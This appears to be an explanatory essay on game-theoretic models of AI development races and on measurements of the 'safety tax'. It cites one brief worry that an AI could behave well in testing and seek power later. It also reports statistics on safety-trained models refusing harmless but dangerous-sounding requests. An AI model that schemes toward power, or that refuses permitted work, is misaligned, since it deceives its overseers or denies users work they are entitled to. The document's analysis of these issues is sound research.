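The abstract of the 2013 report describes it as surprising that the danger increases when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. In the first four rows of the table, the risk rises or stays the same from left to right. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would help. Once it learns that it is weak, or that a rival is just behind, it has a reason to take risks.

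The body of the report qualifies its abstract. Ignorance is always safest, but public information can be safer than private information when enmity and $\mu$ are both low. In the fifth row, making everyone's capabilities public would cut the risk from 39 to 10 percent. These two teams hardly mind losing to each other. But with private information, a weak team has to consider that its rival may be even weaker and therefore more reckless. It would rather win by taking a fairly large risk than let its rival win by taking a very large one. Public information removes that worry, because the weaker team can see that its rival is stronger and so can be careful.

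As $\mu$ grows, private information becomes much safer than public information. A dangerous winner then requires every team to be weak if information is private, but only requires the second team to be close to the first if it is public, which is more likely.

These results also depend on the rule that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this rule in a model of two states developing a dangerous military technology. A lead improves a state's chance of winning without guaranteeing it, and the size of the improvement depends on how decisive the race is. For the values illustrated in the paper, public information is riskier than private information only if the race is decisive enough for a lead of 0.1 to win about 65 percent of the time. In less decisive races, public information is safer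 because a state that is far behind can see that cutting corners is pointless.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles. The United States believed it was behind but couldn't tell by how much, so it built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate public information might have prevented that build-up. In the case of Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in 1957, information sped up the race instead, because the Americans learned that they had a close competitor and hurried to catch up. The examples show that both mechanisms are plausible, but they don't test the model, since a count of missiles or satellites doesn't measure how much safety either side gave up.

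Knowing a rival's capability is also different from knowing its actions. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) notes that observing a rival's actions can't matter in the 2013 model, because each team chooses only once. In the paper's own model, two firms keep advancing until each decides to stop. If each sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that both are rational, the race ends at a definite point whenever the danger eventually outweighs the profit from going further. If they find out too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. The 2013 result is therefore not an argument against inspections to check whether a company has paused.

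### When five teams are safer than two

Adding teams always raises the risk in the public-information case. It also raises the risk in the no-information case, unless every team is already choosing complete safety. With private information, adding teams can lower the risk. In the last two rows of the table, where $\mu$ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five.

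With two teams, a team takes risks only if its capability is below 1.5. The stronger team wins, so the winner has taken risks only if both teams are below 1.5, which happens 9 percent of the time. The average risk in those cases is one third, so the overall risk is 3 percent.

With five teams, each is more willing to take risks and does so if its capability is below 3. But the winner is dangerous only if all five are below 3, which happens about 7.8 percent of the time. The average risk in those cases is only one sixth, because the best of five weak teams is usually close to the threshold. The overall risk is therefore one sixth of 7.8 percent, or about 1.3 percent.

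The exception holds only if skill matters a lot. At this level of enmity, five teams are safer than two when $\mu$ is above about 3.8, but at $\mu = 2$ the risk is 44 percent with five teams and 19 percent with two. The exception also depends on teams keeping their capabilities secret. When capabilities are public, going from two teams to five at $\mu = 5$ raises the risk from 9.7 to 22 percent. Armstrong and colleagues therefore see little practical use in splitting teams up, since someone would have to ensure that the new teams didn't remember each other's capabilities.

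### What the model holds fixed

Many of the conditions that might restrain a real developer are missing from the model, and others are fixed parameters:

- The number of teams. Nobody enters, leaves or merges during the race.
- Enmity, which is the same between every pair of teams.
- The prize. Only the first team to finish gets it, and a close second earns no more than a distant last.
- The law. No regulator inspects the winner's system, and no court makes the winner pay for damage.
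- Customers, who might refuse to buy from a careless company.
- Communication. The teams can't make promises, sign agreements or watch what the others do.
- Time. Each team chooses its safety level once. It can't become more careful after a warning, and nobody recovers from a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest how the equilibrium might come about over time, with each team repeatedly lowering its safety a little in response to the others. But the mathematics doesn't model this process. The first two equilibria come from first-order conditions, so they are points where a tiny change in safety brings a team no gain. The third comes from comparing what the second team gets by overtaking with what it gets by giving way. All three describe where a one-shot game can settle, not how long real developers would take to get there or what might interrupt them.

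The teams also know exactly how dangerous their own systems are, because they choose the risk themselves. The model therefore leaves out developers that deploy an unsafe system because they underestimate its danger.

At least one simplification in the 2013 model understates the danger. The model assumes that the losing teams' carelessness does no harm, but real teams run dangerous tests before the race ends. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let both states' precautions count, the risk rises, because each state then bears only part of the effect of its own carelessness. The two-team race with $\mu = 2$ and $e = 1$, which is perfectly safe without information, would carry a 50 percent risk if both teams' precautions counted equally.

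The model's results depend most on the assumption that safety slows a team down. Bostrom, one of the three authors, also described the race in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Miles Brundage's response appears in *Superintelligence 28*, a set of reading-group notes on the book. Brundage thought the model was probably too simple to fit reality, and valuable mainly for testing assumptions and prompting better models. He doubted that safety and capability trade off as neatly as the model requires. A company may invest in safety out of self-interest if customers reward ethical companies, or if useful AI has to work closely with people for long periods.

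One reader objected that planning should concentrate on the cases where good incentives won't make AI safe, because nobody needs to act in the cases where they will. That is a good reason to study the dangerous cases, but an argument that catastrophe is probable also needs an estimate of how likely those cases are.

### Levers for the authors, evidence for others

Armstrong and colleagues think enmity and the number of teams can be changed, and they write that "friendly teams make friendly AIs". They suggest merging teams, building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. They also raise the possibility of agreements that would move the teams out of the equilibrium when the situation is especially dangerous.

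In the model, five teams with $\mu = 2$, enmity $e = 1$ and public information face a 67 percent risk. Merging into two teams would cut the risk to 42 percent, halving enmity would cut it to 45 percent, and doing both would cut it to 23 percent. "Racing to the Precipice" is less hopeful about changing $\mu$, which depends mostly on the technology, though funders could favour lines of research in which risk-taking brings little advantage. It also expresses doubt that anyone could control what the teams know, and notes that secrecy can undermine trust.

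Some of these measures can work against each other. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, cites the model when he warns that publishing algorithms and source code would give more developers near-leading ability. A leader that needed six more months to build a control mechanism might then have to give up its lead to do so. In the model, the leader's safety level is $\Delta/e$, its lead divided by the level of enmity. Sharing discoveries may lower enmity, but it also shrinks the lead, and if it halves both, safety does not change.

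Later writers generally cite the model with some care. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite it for the claim that market competition or an arms race "could encourage programmers to loosen restraints", which is well within what the model supports. They also don't treat the race as inevitable, arguing that China doesn't yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking it.

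Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, credit the model with being the first to formalise a race to the bottom in this field. They summarise it as showing that knowing too much about a rival's progress makes catastrophe more likely, but they omit the exception for low enmity and low $\mu$. They too think the conditions of the race can be changed. In their own model of two states, a smaller advantage for the winner makes it easier for both states to pause.

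Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, rely more heavily on the 2013 model. Their case against racing rests on the assumption that a racer gives up some safety for a competitive advantage, and they list the model first among works that have argued for this. They don't take competition as given, since they argue that states can influence whether their opponents race. But Armstrong and colleagues assumed the tradeoff between safety and speed when they defined the score as $c - s$, rather than arguing for it. The model would give the same results whether or not the assumption was true of AI, so support for it has to come from evidence about how much time, money and performance developers lose by taking precautions.

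## Models in which safety costs performance

A developer's safety tax is the performance, time or money it gives up to make a system safer. In the 2013 model, complete safety lowers every team's score by one point, regardless of what anyone discovers about making AI safe. Later modellers let the tax vary and found that lowering it doesn't always make AI safer.

These models use a graph with performance on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. A downward-sloping curve shows the highest performance that current methods can reach at each level of safety. A chatbot that refuses every question is at the top left, perfectly safe but useless. As its developer lets it answer more, it becomes more useful and more dangerous, and moves down and to the right. A developer below the curve can improve safety without losing performance. Once on the curve, the developer loses some performance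 with each gain in safety, and this loss is the tax.

### Spending a safety breakthrough on performance

In 2022, Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe built a model of competition around this curve. Modeling Cooperation, a group that worked with Trager to turn the model into a web app, introduces it by asking how AI risk could stay the same after an advance in safety. In its example, researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company and government, but several years later the systems that companies deploy are as risky as before.

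The breakthrough raises the curve, so a system with the same performance is safer. But developers can also build a more powerful system that carries the risk they accepted before, and a developer that doesn't may lose to one that does. This is risk compensation, which also occurs when people wearing seat belts or bicycle helmets take more chances. It usually cancels only part of the safety benefit in those cases, but it can cancel all of it in a race.

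An invented example, much simpler than the 2022 model, shows how. Suppose a system's performance, $p$, can be anything from 0 to 1, and the system causes a disaster with probability $p/K$ (at most 1), where $K$ stands for what everyone knows about safety. Two developers compete, and each one's chance of winning is its share of their combined performance. The winner earns $p$ if there is no disaster, and every other outcome pays zero. If its rival chooses performance $q$, a developer expects

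$$\frac{p}{p+q} \times p \times \left(1 - \frac{p}{K}\right).$$

In equilibrium both choose $p = 3K/5$, as long as that is no more than 1.

| Safety knowledge ($K$) | Performance each developer chooses | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 60% |
| 1.6 | 0.96 | 60% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 10 | 1 | 10% |

Doubling safety knowledge from 0.8 to 1.6 doubles performance and leaves the risk unchanged. After that, the developers reach what Trager and colleagues call the performance boundary, where more performance is prohibitively expensive. They can't turn further safety gains into performance, so the risk falls.

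A lone developer with the same payoffs would choose $p = K/2$ and run a 50 percent risk. Here too, more knowledge wouldn't reduce the risk until performance reached its limit. Modeling Cooperation likewise says that risk compensation can happen without competitors, and that externalities and a lack of regulation make it more likely.

Because performance can't exceed the boundary, developers that didn't care about disasters would choose the maximum from the start, and any safety research would reduce their risk. Raising $K$ from 1.25 to 1.6 would cut that risk from 80 to 62.5 percent, while the risk for the more careful pair in the table would stay at 60 percent. Modeling Cooperation concludes that small safety improvements may do the most good when companies are not safety-conscious. It adds that the model leaves out the possibility that a safety discovery might help researchers push the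 boundary outwards. Some risk compensation would then return.

In the 2022 model, safety research can increase the total risk, but only if the improvement helps at every level of performance and the model uses a particular formula to determine the winner. Modeling Cooperation calls these assumptions "quite restrictive" and thinks the result is very unlikely to apply in practice.

A lone developer can produce the same effect if it has something to lose. Suppose it is already worth 1 before it deploys anything, and a disaster would wipe that out. With $K = 1$ it deploys nothing, so there is no risk. With $K = 2$ it chooses a performance of 0.5 and a 25 percent risk, and with $K = 3$ it chooses the maximum performance and a 33 percent risk. By $K = 6$ the risk is down to 17 percent. The risk therefore rises when a system has just become safe enough to be worth deploying. This example also assumes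 that safety knowledge helps at every level of performance, so it doesn't show that the problem is common.

### The laggard's choice

Developers are rarely equally advanced, and the one behind has different reasons to take risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can each deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard leaves the risky technology alone unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is close behind, it takes safety risks to try to get ahead.

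Helping the laggard can therefore raise the shared risk, if catching up tempts it to deploy, or lower it, if the laggard no longer needs to gamble. In the 2013 model, helping the laggard never lowers the risk when capabilities are public, because a longer lead only makes the race safer. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a simplified race, so the gamble isn't only a theoretical possibility.

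*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard in a technology race gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. Under some conditions neither side gains by breaking the pact, so it needs no outside enforcer.

How hard the tax presses on either side depends on how much a small lead matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose work on public and private information the previous section described, give state $i$ a chance of winning equal to

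$$\frac{e^{mk_i}}{e^{mk_i} + e^{mk_j}},$$

where $k$ is each state's performance after paying for safety and $m$ is the decisiveness of the race. (Here $e$ is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and not enmity.) Suppose two states are level and one gives up 0.1 of performance for safety. Its chance of winning falls from 50 to 47.5 percent if $m$ is 1, to 35 percent if $m$ is 6, and to about 5 percent if $m$ is 30. The tax is the same each time, but only in the last case is it nearly fatal. As $m$ approaches zero, both states choose complete safety.

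Emery-Xu and colleagues find this pattern in the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb would work. American spending on the project reached 0.4 percent of national income in 1944. The first test went ahead although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere, which his colleagues had calculated was improbable. Growing certainty about the physics can't fully explain the haste, because the United States had also entered the war by 1942.

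### The price of computing power

The models so far give each developer its capability at the start. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, make developers buy it, in the form of computing power ("compute"), and ask whether someone who controlled the price could make AI safer. Each developer divides its compute between performance ($X_p$) and safety ($X_s$), which produce

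$$p = BX_p^{\beta} \quad \text{and} \quad s = AX_s^{\alpha}p^{-\theta}.$$

Here $s$ is the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster, so $s = 4$ means odds of four to one, or an 80 percent chance. $A$ and $B$ measure how productive the developer is, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ how quickly extra compute yields results. The safety tax, $\theta$, is positive if a more powerful system is harder to make safe, and negative if performance and safety reinforce each other, as they might in a self-driving car that nobody would buy unless it was both capable and safe.

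Doubling both amounts of compute multiplies performance by $2^{\beta}$ and the odds of safety by $2^{\alpha - \theta\beta}$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5 and the chance of safety starts at 80 percent, doubling both amounts lowers that chance to 77 percent when $\theta$ is 1.5 and raises it to 83 percent when $\theta$ is 0.5. Jensen and colleagues find that, when developers are identical, raising the price of compute makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if $\theta$ is greater than $\alpha/\beta$, which is 1 in this example.

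Making chips more expensive would therefore help only if the safety tax is not just positive but large enough that safety falls behind when developers spend more on everything. Jensen's own summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, describes this as a restatement of the idea that slowing AI down could make it safer.

Different prices for different developers have less predictable effects:

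- A large enough subsidy to one developer can bring the risk as close to zero as one likes, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can afford to be careful. This fails if the developer wants more performance for its own sake.
- A smaller subsidy can raise the risk, since rivals may cut corners to keep up.
- Subsidising a developer that takes safety more seriously than its rival helps if the rival thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner can cause a disaster. If they differ only a little, the subsidy can do harm. The careless one responds to its rival's advantage by cutting corners, whereas the careful one would have responded less.

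Jensen and colleagues tested these claims by solving the model on a computer for many combinations of values. They accepted a claim if it held in every combination they tried, but didn't prove that it holds in general. In the summary, Jensen is lukewarm about changing prices alone and suggests that a discount for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better.

### How large is the tax?

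*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) calls the tradeoff between compute and safety one of the "familiar mechanisms" of this literature. The tradeoff is familiar largely because modellers assume it, but researchers who train language models have measured a similar one, mostly by training models to refuse harmful requests and testing whether they get worse at other tasks.

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took s1.1-32B, a model already trained to reason at length before answering, and trained it on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. One set of responses, SafeChain, included long reasoning, while the other, DirectRefusal, had a short fixed thought followed by a refusal. They then tested the model on mathematics and science, and counted how often it gave harmful answers to new questions.

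| Version of the model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but the model lost more performance than it had gained from reasoning training. Huang and colleagues concluded that the tradeoff seemed unavoidable with this way of training. After SafeChain, a different model, LIMO32B, fell from 49 to 41 percent accuracy on the science questions and gave slightly more harmful answers than before.

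Results like these influenced how researchers defined the safety tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause, and says that a slight loss remained even with methods meant to prevent it.

By 2026, the loss of reasoning ability from safety training looked much less inevitable. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces much of the loss to safety examples written by people or by other models. Rewriting the DirectRefusal examples to resemble the trained model's own output improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2 percent, and the loss was larger when the examples differed more from that output. This suggests that part of the loss developers accepted in 2025 came from poorly matched data.

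Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trained models on safety and reasoning together. Whenever a safety update would have made reasoning worse, they removed the conflicting part. Average scores on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge went from 45.9 to 47.4 percent for their smallest model, from 65.5 to 64.8 for the next smallest, and from 73.4 to 73.8 for a larger one. The changes for the two larger models are hard to distinguish from zero, because one of the tests has only 30 problems and one more correct answer on it moves the average by about 0.7 points.

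Safety training instead reduced performance on harmless requests that sounded dangerous. The middle model refused 4.7 percent of these requests before the training and 47.7 percent after it. When Sun and colleagues added harmless questions to the training, the refusal rate fell to 22.3 percent, but the model scored about three points worse on their safety tests. The reasoning results appear to come from the version that refused 47.7 percent, because the safety scores match.

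Safety training can also make a model less useful without making it refuse. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, disabled the refusal mechanism in four open models and had another AI system judge whether the original or the altered version gave more helpful answers to harmless but sensitive-sounding questions. When both versions answered, they differed mostly in how practical and complete their answers were. The loss of helpfulness was greater in most of the five other languages tested than in English. In some of the exceptions, the loss was small only because safety training had had little effect in that language. A benchmark of reasoning in English would miss nearly all of these losses.

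Some safeguards run outside the model, such as Anthropic's classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for dangerous exchanges. The first version increased compute use by 23.7 percent and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a successor that runs a lightweight check on every exchange and a more compute-intensive one only on suspicious exchanges. It uses one-fortieth of the compute of the researchers' baseline, which is a different system from the first version, and refuses 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic. A developer that adopted such safeguards early needed much more compute for them than one that waited, which gives a small advantage to adopting them late.

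### When safety work helps the product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer, began largely as safety research. It made models somewhat worse at translation and reading comprehension, but it also turned text predictors into assistants that follow instructions, which customers wanted. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that a newer method, adding examples of well-behaved AI to the text a model first learns from, has only a marginal effect on general ability. The paper argues that developers are more likely to adopt a method if it barely reduces ability and fits easily into existing training.

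A crude safeguard can also allow an earlier release. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, because it feared misuse. It sent biologists to a less capable model, but everyone else could use the new one. Biologists lost nearly all the benefit of the new model, but Anthropic's alternative was to withhold it from everyone until it had a better filter.

Anthropic could recover some of that loss too. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed, for approved customers. By Anthropic's count, Fable 5 switches to the weaker model in under 5 percent of sessions. Filters also need upkeep, and Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as it adapted its safeguards to new threats.

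Nearly all these figures concern misuse, where a person asks for something harmful. Carlsmith worries about a system that behaves well in testing and seeks power later. The burden of safeguarding against that can't yet be estimated, because nobody knows what safeguards would be enough. It may consist mainly of delay. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra would barely affect benchmark scores, but it kept a finished model off the market. The shrinking performance penalty for refusals is therefore good evidence against the race models' assumption for ordinary products, but weaker evidence against it for the systems that the catastrophe arguments describe.

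Developers may not adopt a precaution even if it reduces usefulness only slightly. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that a model in which developers weigh safety against usefulness is a good description of a reasonable developer in a hurry. The model fits poorly in other situations, where lost usefulness may be less than half of what determines whether a precaution is politically feasible.

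### If safety were free

Suppose that complete safety lowers a team's score in the 2013 model by $t$ points instead of 1. Dividing every score by $t$ doesn't change who wins, so the original formulas still work if we replace $\mu$, the maximum capability, with $\mu/t$. Take five teams with $\mu = 2$ and enmity of 1. When $t = 1$, the risk of disaster is 60 percent if the teams know nothing about capabilities and 67 percent if they know their own or everyone's. When $t = 0.1$, the risk is zero if they know nothing, about 0.02 percent if they know only their own capability, and 12 percent if they know everyone's. When $t = 0$, there is no risk in any of the three cases.

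If safety does not reduce performance, a developer that is behind also has no reason to gamble on cutting corners, since doing so would not help it catch up. Learning that a rival is close is no longer dangerous either. Risk compensation also requires a tradeoff between safety and performance. If the safest system is also the best one, as with the self-driving car, developers gain nothing by giving up the added safety from a breakthrough in exchange for performance.

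Jensen and colleagues' pricing result reverses when $\theta$ is zero or negative. $\theta$ is then always below $\alpha/\beta$, so making compute more expensive would make AI less safe. A large enough subsidy to one developer still drives the risk towards zero. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the more productive developer is also still the better choice, unless $\theta$ is −1 or lower. Even at $\theta = 0$, safety isn't quite free in their model, because developers have to buy the compute they use for precautions. Externalities can still lead them to buy too little.

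## What changes when the number of competitors changes

In the 2013 model, adding teams usually increases the danger, except when skill matters a lot and teams keep their capabilities secret. But each team in that model chooses only once, so the model can't show how much time competition takes from safety work.

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, adds a time dimension to the race model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026). Several developers go through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer uses a constant share of its compute for capabilities research, 5 percent for safety research, and the rest to serve customers. A larger capabilities share shortens the takeoff period less than proportionally, because everyone's compute doubles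 every six months. Cutting the share from 50 to 25 percent lengthens the period only from 18 months to 22.1.

### Why a developer won't wait another month

The danger comes from running capable models and from training new ones whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research reduces both dangers for every later model. If developers take a month longer to reach each new level of capability, researchers learn more beforehand, but everyone is also exposed to the existing models for longer.

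The total hazard over the takeoff period is $H$, and the probability of catastrophe is $1 - e^{-H}$. Gan defines the value of a month, $V$, as the amount by which one more month of delay reduces $H$. If $V$ is 8 percent, another month lowers $H$ by 0.08. In the main version of the model, $V$ is high when developers race and falls as they slow down. Each developer therefore slows down only until the benefit of another month no longer outweighs the disadvantages of waiting.

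Waiting lowers a developer's expected payoff partly because later payoffs are discounted, at a monthly rate, $r$, that Gan sets at 0.25 percent. Waiting also lowers the developer's odds in the contest for commercial leadership. Every developer that survives the takeoff keeps a business worth $B$, and one of them also wins a prize worth $\Pi$. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by $e^{\kappa}$. Gan uses $\kappa = 0.075$, so a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5.

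Suppose three developers compete for a prize worth $3B$. Each has a one-in-three chance of winning and expects $2B$ if there is no catastrophe. Arriving a month earlier than the others raises a developer's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points, which is worth $0.05B$, or 2.5 percent of what it expects. With the 0.25 percent from discounting, the developer gains 2.75 percent for each month it saves.

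The developers also share the hazard, since a catastrophe caused by any system ruins all of them. But each developer's system contributes only a third of the hazard, so a developer that delays a month on its own reduces the total by only $V/3$. It therefore accepts the delay only if $V/3$ is at least 2.75 percent, which requires $V$ to be at least 8.25 percent.

With $N$ developers, and with $\pi = \Pi/(\Pi + NB)$ for the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain, the balance is

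$$\frac{V}{N} = r + \frac{\kappa(N-1)\pi}{N}, \quad \text{which gives} \quad V = Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi.$$

The 8.25 percent is the sum of 0.25 percentage points for discounting, 0.5 for the shared hazard and 7.5 for the contest. If a common rule set the same research share for everyone, no developer would lose its place by waiting, and the industry would take the whole hazard into account. The best common rule for the developers would therefore slow them until $V = r$, or 0.25 percent. Racing developers accept another month of waiting only if it reduces the hazard by 33 times as much.

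### From one developer to five

| Developers | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number, under the best common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two, racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

A single developer would choose the same pace as the common rule, because with $N = 1$ the condition becomes $V = r$. It would take nearly six years, even though it ignored all harm to outsiders, because it would lose everything it had in a catastrophe.

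The figures for three developers are inputs to the model. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which gives them "for the sake of example". Gan then assumed that three racing developers would spend half their compute on capability research, and chose $\kappa$ to make that true. The model therefore can't show that a race among three developers would be that fast or that dangerous. It calculates how the speed and the danger would change with more developers, fewer developers, or a common rule.

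The figures for four and five are the same because both reach the model's upper limit. At that limit, developers spend 5 percent of their compute on safety and 95 percent on research, leaving none for customers. Real companies would run out of money, but Gan leaves revenue during the takeoff out of the developers' payoffs.

The 6 percent risk depends on a very long delay. If the delay added by the common rule is capped at 12 months, the lowest possible risk is 47 percent, with a 30-month takeoff. That is only slightly safer than two developers racing with no rule.

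When the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, Gan finds that a common rule reduces it to 3.8 percent. Racing is still worse, but by 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, discounting and shared hazard alone push developers past the assumed speed, so competition isn't needed to explain it. The result also depends on safety research making progress during a delay. If researchers learned nothing, slowing down would only prolong everyone's exposure, so racing developers wouldn't do it and a common rule wouldn't require it.

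### How much danger each developer adds

The table assumes that the total hazard at a given speed does not depend on the number of developers. When a fourth developer joins, each of the original three therefore becomes responsible for a quarter of the hazard instead of a third, as if its system had become safer. Gan makes this assumption to isolate the effect on incentives, not to describe how a real newcomer would change the danger.

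Alternatively, each developer's system could carry a fixed hazard, so going from three systems to four would raise the total hazard by a third. Under this assumption, Gan's formulas give different values of $V$ at which developers stop slowing down, and a higher value means a faster race.

| Racing developers | Required $V$ if they divide a fixed hazard | Required $V$ if each adds the same hazard |
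|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 7.5% |

In the right-hand column, each developer races less once there are more than three. As rivals join, its chance of winning the prize shrinks, but it would still lose its existing business in a catastrophe, so it gains less from hurrying relative to what it could lose. The same effect occurs in the middle column, but each developer's shrinking share of the hazard outweighs it. Gan's result that four developers race harder than three depends entirely on how the model divides the hazard.

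Total risk still rises with the number of developers, at least from one to five, the range Gan checked. In the right-hand column, for instance, five developers choose the same speed as two, but five systems carry two and a half times the hazard of two. Either version supports the claim that more competitors mean more danger, but only the first supports the claim that more competitors make each company more reckless.

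Gan also estimates how much of the risk comes from competition. With three developers, the risk would fall from 75 to 12 percent if they no longer gained anything by being early but still shared the hazard. A common rule would bring it down to 6 percent, so competition seems to account for 91 percent of the difference between 75 and 6 percent.

If the contest instead stays and each developer has to count all the hazard its own research adds, the risk falls to 33 percent. Removing the contest afterwards closes only the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The share of the gap attributed to the contest depends on which cause is removed first, because the two causes multiply each other. A developer that counts a third of the hazard acts as if every reason to hurry, including the prize, were three times as strong.

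The average over the two orders is 65 percent. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, the average falls to 44 percent. The model therefore doesn't support the claim that competition for the prize is nearly the whole problem. In the main case, making developers bear the danger they create would remove more than half of the gap, even if the prize stayed the same.

### If everyone published everything

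In Gan's model, full and immediate publication would end the race without reducing the number of developers. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, all of them would work from the same knowledge, so none could get ahead and they would finish at the same time.

The shared hazard would no longer distort their choices either. If one of three developers did extra research, all three would speed up, but only by a third as much as if they had all done it. That developer would get a third of the benefit of finishing earlier and face a third of the added hazard. It would therefore weigh the two in the same proportion as the whole industry and stop at $V = r$.

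The 2013 model implies the opposite when capabilities are public, because publication would remove the lead that allows the leader to take more precautions. The models disagree because a team in the 2013 model can still win by cutting its own precautions. Gan holds safety spending fixed and allows no team to keep an advantage, so teams can't cut precautions to win.

Real publication would differ from this ideal, partly because a delay gives the publisher a head start. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, a page from a research group that tracks the industry, models that anyone can download trail closed ones by 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities. With Gan's value of $\kappa$, a six-month head start multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.6. The gap between downloadable and closed models suggests how far current releases are from sharing everything at once, though it isn't purely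 a publication delay, since the best downloadable model came from a different company, Z.ai.

Developers could also keep their best findings secret while using everyone else's. And foreign companies would read what domestic ones published, a complication Gan leaves out.

The AI Futures Project proposes a narrower requirement. Companies would have to use a minimum share of their compute, perhaps 5 percent at first and 25 percent later, for safety research and publish the results. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay for the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors, so it would have little reason to cheat. The group warns that a company forced to publish all its code might keep its most advanced methods out of its safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful.

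### When only one developer holds back

Gan also fixes one developer's research share at a lower level and calculates how the other two respond. Without any restraint, all three spend 50 percent of their compute on research and the risk is 75 percent.

| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one developer holds back | Risk if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
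| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

Restraint by one developer achieves 27 to 30 percent of what the same restraint would achieve if it bound everyone. That is a large benefit for the world if the risk really is 75 percent. But in the first row, the restrained developer finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of the prize falls from one third to about 1 percent. With Gan's figures in the payoff formula, the developer is about a fifth worse off by its own valuation, even though a catastrophe has become less likely. Each rival's expected payoff roughly doubles.

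When one developer holds back, its rivals may slow down or speed up. They become likelier to win, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But an extra month of lead can also do more for their chances, which is a reason to speed up. Near the point where everyone races equally, a small step back by one developer slows the others only if $\Pi/B$, the value of the prize relative to the existing business, is greater than $N(N-2)$. With two developers, this is always true. With three, the prize has to be worth more than three times the existing business, and in Gan's main case it is worth exactly three times as much. With four, it has to be worth more than eight times as much, or the rivals speed up. The claim that one developer's restraint doesn't stop the others is therefore weakest when there are only two.

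Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that the heads of six AI and chip companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Each company agreed to have internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. In December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year and to aim for the first board reviews by the end of January (The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The Accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed.

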